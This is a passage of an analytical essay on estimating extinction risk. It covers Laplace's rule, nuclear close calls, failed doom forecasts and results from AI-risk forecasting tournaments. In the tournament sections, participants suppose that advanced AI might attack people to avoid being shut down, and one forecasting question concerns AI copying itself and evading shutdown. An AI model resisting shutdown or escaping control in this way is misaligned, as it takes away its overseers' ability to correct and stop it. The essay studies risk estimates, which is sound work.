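After 81 years without extinction, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance of extinction next year, or about 1.2%, and a 55% chance over the next century. Few people would accept the 55% figure, and most of it comes from the prior. The rule assumes that before any evidence, every annual probability of extinction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so someone applying it in 1945 would have put the chance of extinction in the first year at 50%.

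The answer also depends on what counts as a trial, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain. If each year is a trial, the rule gives about a 50% chance of extinction in the next 81 years. If the whole nuclear age is one trial, it gives 1 in 3. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that avoids this problem. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is

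1/(1 + t/T).

This again gives a 1.2% chance of nuclear extinction next year. Their formula still counts one imaginary event. The record here is short and there is reason to expect a long wait before the event, and they warn that the formula performs poorly under those conditions.

If the prior is instead spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 a year, the average estimate starts at about 0.07% a year, and 81 years of survival lower it only to 0.05%. That is less than a twentieth of Laplace's figure, from the same record. Freitas-Groff cites a much lower published estimate of 1 in 2 million a year, which covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. Humanity's survival since 1945 is almost no help in choosing between these estimates.

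### Close calls and the step from war to extinction

Close calls add information that bare survival lacks, because they show how often the world has come near to nuclear war. Reed (2022), in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, describes four:

- In 1961 a B-52 bomber crashed in North Carolina with two nuclear bombs. On one of them, a single switch out of four safety mechanisms prevented detonation.
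- In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces fired on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By Reed's account most of the crew wanted to fire back, and Vasili Arkhipov alone refused.
- In 1980 a dropped wrench led to the explosion of a missile in Arkansas, which threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate.
- In 1995 a scientific rocket launched from Norway looked like a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether Russia should retaliate.

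Reed assigns each of the four incidents a 50% chance of catastrophe, which gives a 1 in 16 chance of escaping all four. The 50% is an assumption, and surviving all four is evidence against it, because that outcome is 16 times as probable if the incidents carried almost no risk. But with only four escapes, a relative likelihood cutoff of 0.1 excludes only chances of catastrophe above 44% per incident. A better estimate requires studying the incidents themselves to find what else would have had to fail for each to end in catastrophe. Reed cites the engineer Martin Hellman, who compares this with estimating the failure rate of a reactor design that has not yet failed.

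Reed draws the more radical conclusion that the absence of nuclear war does not show that deterrence is safe. Suppose many parallel worlds exist, all identical to ours until the first nuclear test, and 95% of them have since had a nuclear catastrophe that killed 95% of their people. About half of everyone alive in the 2020s would still live in an undamaged world, because each undamaged world would have far more people than a damaged one. It would then be unsurprising to find oneself in an undamaged world. In a forum version of the paper, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, Reed is about 60% confident that such worlds exist and that most of them have had a catastrophe.

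As in the earlier discussion of the anthropic shadow, the conclusion depends on the choice of observer class. Suppose the alternative to Reed's dangerous scenario is a safer one in which only 5% of worlds have a catastrophe. Under SSA, if the observer class is everyone alive in the 2020s, observing an undamaged world favours the safer scenario by only about 2 to 1. If the class is all humans born so far, the ratio is about 18 to 1. Under SIA, it is 19 to 1. Reed's claim that survival shows little therefore requires both the many worlds and the narrower observer class. A simpler reason for caution about nuclear risk is that 81 years is a short time.

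Even a full nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction. If 95% of people died, as Reed assumes, about 400 million would survive, and Reed leaves open whether humanity would then die out. The yearly extinction risk from nuclear war is the chance of war that year multiplied by the chance that the war kills everyone. For 1962, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction given war and estimated a risk more than 250 times their tightest bound on natural extinction risk.

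But 1962 was an exceptional year. No two states have fought a nuclear war since 1945, so the 2.8% limit applies to nuclear war as well as to extinction. If we again assume that a nuclear war would have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk from nuclear war is at most about 1 in 35,000 a year. This limit is far lower than the one from survival alone, but only because of the assumed 0.1%.

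### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The nuclear record offers less comfort about AI because the two dangers work differently. People in remote places might survive a nuclear war because nobody would be trying to reach them, while an AI with the goal of eliminating humans could keep trying. Nuclear weapons have also stayed in the hands of a few states because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, whereas anyone with the right hardware can run a copied AI system.

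The incentives to use nuclear weapons and AI also differ. Nuclear states keep their weapons mainly to deter attack and have strong reasons never to fire them. Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that by the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first less attractive. AI is valuable only when people use it, so companies and governments have reasons to deploy it widely and give it more to do. One safety advantage of constant use is that developers see many small failures and can learn from them.

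The most important difference for the survival argument is how fast AI changes. Nuclear arsenals have had their basic destructive power for decades, so surviving a year in the 1980s is some evidence about the risk today. AI systems from a few years ago could do much less than current ones, so living safely with them is weak evidence about their successors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about. Freitas-Groff is just as doubtful about his own estimate from AI incidents, because in 2023 he could find at most a few dozen fatal ones.

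The record is also very short. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by December 2026 people had lived with widely used, general-purpose AI for about four years. Systems that can carry out long tasks on their own are newer. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, four years of survival rule out only yearly extinction risks above 44%. Laplace's rule would put the risk for the next year at 1 in 6, which is no more credible than the 50% it gives for 1945.

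Humanity has not yet faced AI that could overpower it, so there is no survival record to use. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is just its prior. An estimate of the risk has to come from evidence about how capable such systems will be, what they will try to do and whether people could stop them.

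## Do failed predictions and sceptical forecasters justify a low estimate?

Sceptics about AI risk also point to the record of the people who issue warnings. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen placed fear of AI in a long line of moral panics about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, though he conceded that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also looks for a common pattern behind the many predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, but treats each prediction's plausibility as a separate matter.

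### Failed warnings

Many of the best-known failed predictions were not forecasts of extinction. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines then killed millions, far fewer than he forecast. In the late 1990s many experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, partly because governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

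Some warnings did concern the whole species. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated before the first test that it would not. In 2008 two critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked an American court to halt it because they feared it could produce a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. It began colliding particles in 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. Teller and the collider's critics said that extinction might happen, which is a much weaker claim than Ehrlich's.

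A harmless outcome counts more against a warning that gave a higher probability of disaster. Suppose people warn of ten independent dangers and give each a 10% chance of causing doom. Even if they are exactly right about the odds, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten dangers pass harmlessly. That chance falls below 10% only with 22 such dangers, or with 230 if each has a 1% chance of causing doom. If each has a 90% chance, ten in a row would pass harmlessly only once in 10 billion times. A run of failed warnings is therefore strong evidence against people who were nearly certain of doom and weak evidence against people who thought it unlikely but possible.

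The examples also depend on who collects them. The blogger Scott Alexander objects to people who cite one false alarm, such as old fears about coffee, as a reason to dismiss AI risk. He points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which both did enormous harm. False alarms would support a general rule only if someone showed that they outnumber neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He sees the same weakness in an argument he used to like for taking AI risk seriously. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms about a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but that shows only that experts are sometimes wrong.

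Every extinction forecast that anyone has checked must have failed, since a correct one would have left nobody to check it. The failures are still evidence against the forecasts, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette is evidence that the gun had few bullets. Anyone who gave a 90% chance of extinction by 2000 gave humanity only a 10% chance of surviving, and deserves less trust now. Famine forecasts are a simpler test of a forecaster's judgement, because plenty of people would have been alive to confirm Ehrlich's. His failure shows that an expert can be confident about a disaster and badly wrong. That is a good reason to distrust someone who is 95% sure that AI will kill everyone, but little reason to lower an estimate of 5%.

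### Thorstad's demand for evidence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, considers it implausible from the outset that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk, so he thinks the claim should start with a low probability. He argues that the claim's defenders have not offered enough evidence to raise that probability much. His argument does not rely on humanity's long survival or on failed predictions of doom.

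Thorstad comes closest to arguing from track records when he discusses "regression to the inscrutable" in his podcast interview *David Thorstad: evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*. He means that concern tends to move towards dangers that are hard to study, while the dangers that scientists can study well turn out to be small. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over a century fit this description: 0.01% for natural causes, 0.1% for nuclear war, 3.3% for engineered pathogens and 10% for AI.

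One explanation is that people overestimate risks when they lack evidence to correct their guesses. But the same pattern would appear if new dangers really were larger, because AI has no long record like the one that makes natural risks easy to bound. Thorstad's observation is a good reason to examine the high estimates closely, but we can't tell from it whether they are too high.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* contains his most detailed criticism of an argument for AI risk. The singularity hypothesis holds that AI will improve its own design at an accelerating pace until it far exceeds human intelligence. Thorstad replies that progress usually gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step, such as building hardware,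 can also hold up everything else. These are serious objections to assuming that AI will improve so rapidly. However, the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers, which might offset the growing difficulty. AI could also become dangerous through steady progress.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* is easy to mistake for an argument that the risk is low. In fact it grants a high risk for the sake of argument and concludes that reducing the risk is then worth less than people suppose. In the simplest case, every century has the same extinction risk r and the same value v, so the expected value of the future is

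v(1 − r)/r.

Removing all of this century's risk raises the expected value of the future to v/r, a gain of exactly v. If r is 20%, the expected future grows from four centuries to five. If r is 1%, it grows from 99 to 100. A higher risk does not make safety more valuable in this model, because later centuries are just as dangerous.

The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low, so surviving this century secures an enormous future. Thorstad thinks the strong versions of this hypothesis deserve a tiny probability because they combine several bold claims: a risk of perhaps 10–20% this century, a fall of four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then safety for a million years or more. Even if he is right, that is little evidence against the first claim alone, which is the only one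 about how likely AI is to kill everyone soon.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell disputes where Thorstad puts the burden of proof. He argues that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible from the outset, and that neither side may treat its starting point as correct until the other disproves it. He finds some of Thorstad's apparent assumptions themselves implausible, such as the confidence that people will not settle other star systems within 2,000 years. He also argues that refusing to give a probability is in practice the same as giving zero. Thorstad replies that there are so many strong claims about the distant future, and they conflict so often, that most must have very low probabilities.

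That answer works better against detailed stories about the next million years than against the claim that AI could cause extinction this century. Thorstad is right that anyone who proposes 10% should have to defend it, but so should anyone who proposes 0.1%, because a lack of good evidence for 10% is not evidence for 0.1%.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to try to get defensible risk estimates. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. From June to October, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and they could win prizes for written arguments that helped others.

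Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for the long-run questions the tournament's organisers paid participants partly for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for AI.

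| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction from AI is about an eighth of the experts' figure, but 88 times their own 0.0043% forecast for extinction from non-human causes. So although they were sceptical of high AI risk, they thought AI was much more likely to cause extinction than the kind of hazard humanity has always survived.

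The most common argument for a low forecast was that killing almost everyone is extremely difficult. One team mentioned the two million people who live in the Sahara, and others mentioned isolated tribes that depend on nobody else and would pose no threat to an AI. Another team argued that even the most generous reading of the base rate made extinction very unlikely. Several cited the poor record of AI forecasts, including predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that had not come true. Participants who argued for a higher forecast pointed to rapid progress in AI and said that advanced systems might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or attack people to avoid being shut down.

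Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. Predicting others' forecasts well may be a sign of good judgement. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, so it may also reflect that they are a small community who know each other's opinions.

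The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, replying to readers of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and experts. The size of that effect remained unknown, so the second digit of an estimate like "0.38%" is not reliable.

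### Why did debate change so few minds?

Four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply and found other people's notes hasty. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. In support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

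Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined the disagreement more thoroughly in a follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy (the institute's funder) and the effective altruism community had referred the concerned experts, so they were not a random sample of the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

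The sceptics and the concerned participants learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely changed. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from the public and policymakers after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

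The groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group less worried if it was no. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

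The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%.

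These dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived, so much of the dispute was about which reference class to use. Some sceptics also objected to being called sceptics, because they thought a 1% risk of extinction was alarmingly high.

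### Does short-range accuracy carry over to 2100?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly about politics and economics. There is little evidence about forecasting accuracy over longer periods. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy declined with time, especially on topics where specialists had shown no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

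By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

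The errors on these four questions probably have the same underlying cause, so they are weaker evidence than four separate errors would be. Both groups also expected much more progress than occurred in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

Always predicting no change did as well overall as individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change works well on most questions but fails badly on the few where change is fast, and extinction from AI would be one of those.

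The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the test gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

More recent results confirm that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, shows that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

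Sceptics who come to expect faster AI progress should raise their estimates of extinction risk, but not necessarily to a pessimist's level. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median by 2200 was 3%. Someone who shares the superforecasters' other assumptions but expects such AI much sooner should therefore put the risk by 2100 at around 1%, which is several times the original median but still well below 20%.

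Expert estimates of catastrophe have also stayed fairly low. The survey's next round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35% and 5%. The two panels contained different people, so the lower figures don't prove that estimates fell, but rapid progress has not produced an obvious rise.

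In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Using AI systems instead of superforecasters therefore does not solve the problem of long-range accuracy.

Reaching 2100 without extinction from AI would not settle the disagreement either, because both groups expected survival. It would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. The choice between them has to rest on their reasons, such as how hard it would be for an AI to reach the last isolated communities. A reader who trusts the two groups equally should average their figures, which gives about 1.7%. An estimate below 0.5% would require giving the experts less than 5% of the weight, and nothing in the forecasters' records so far justifies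 that.
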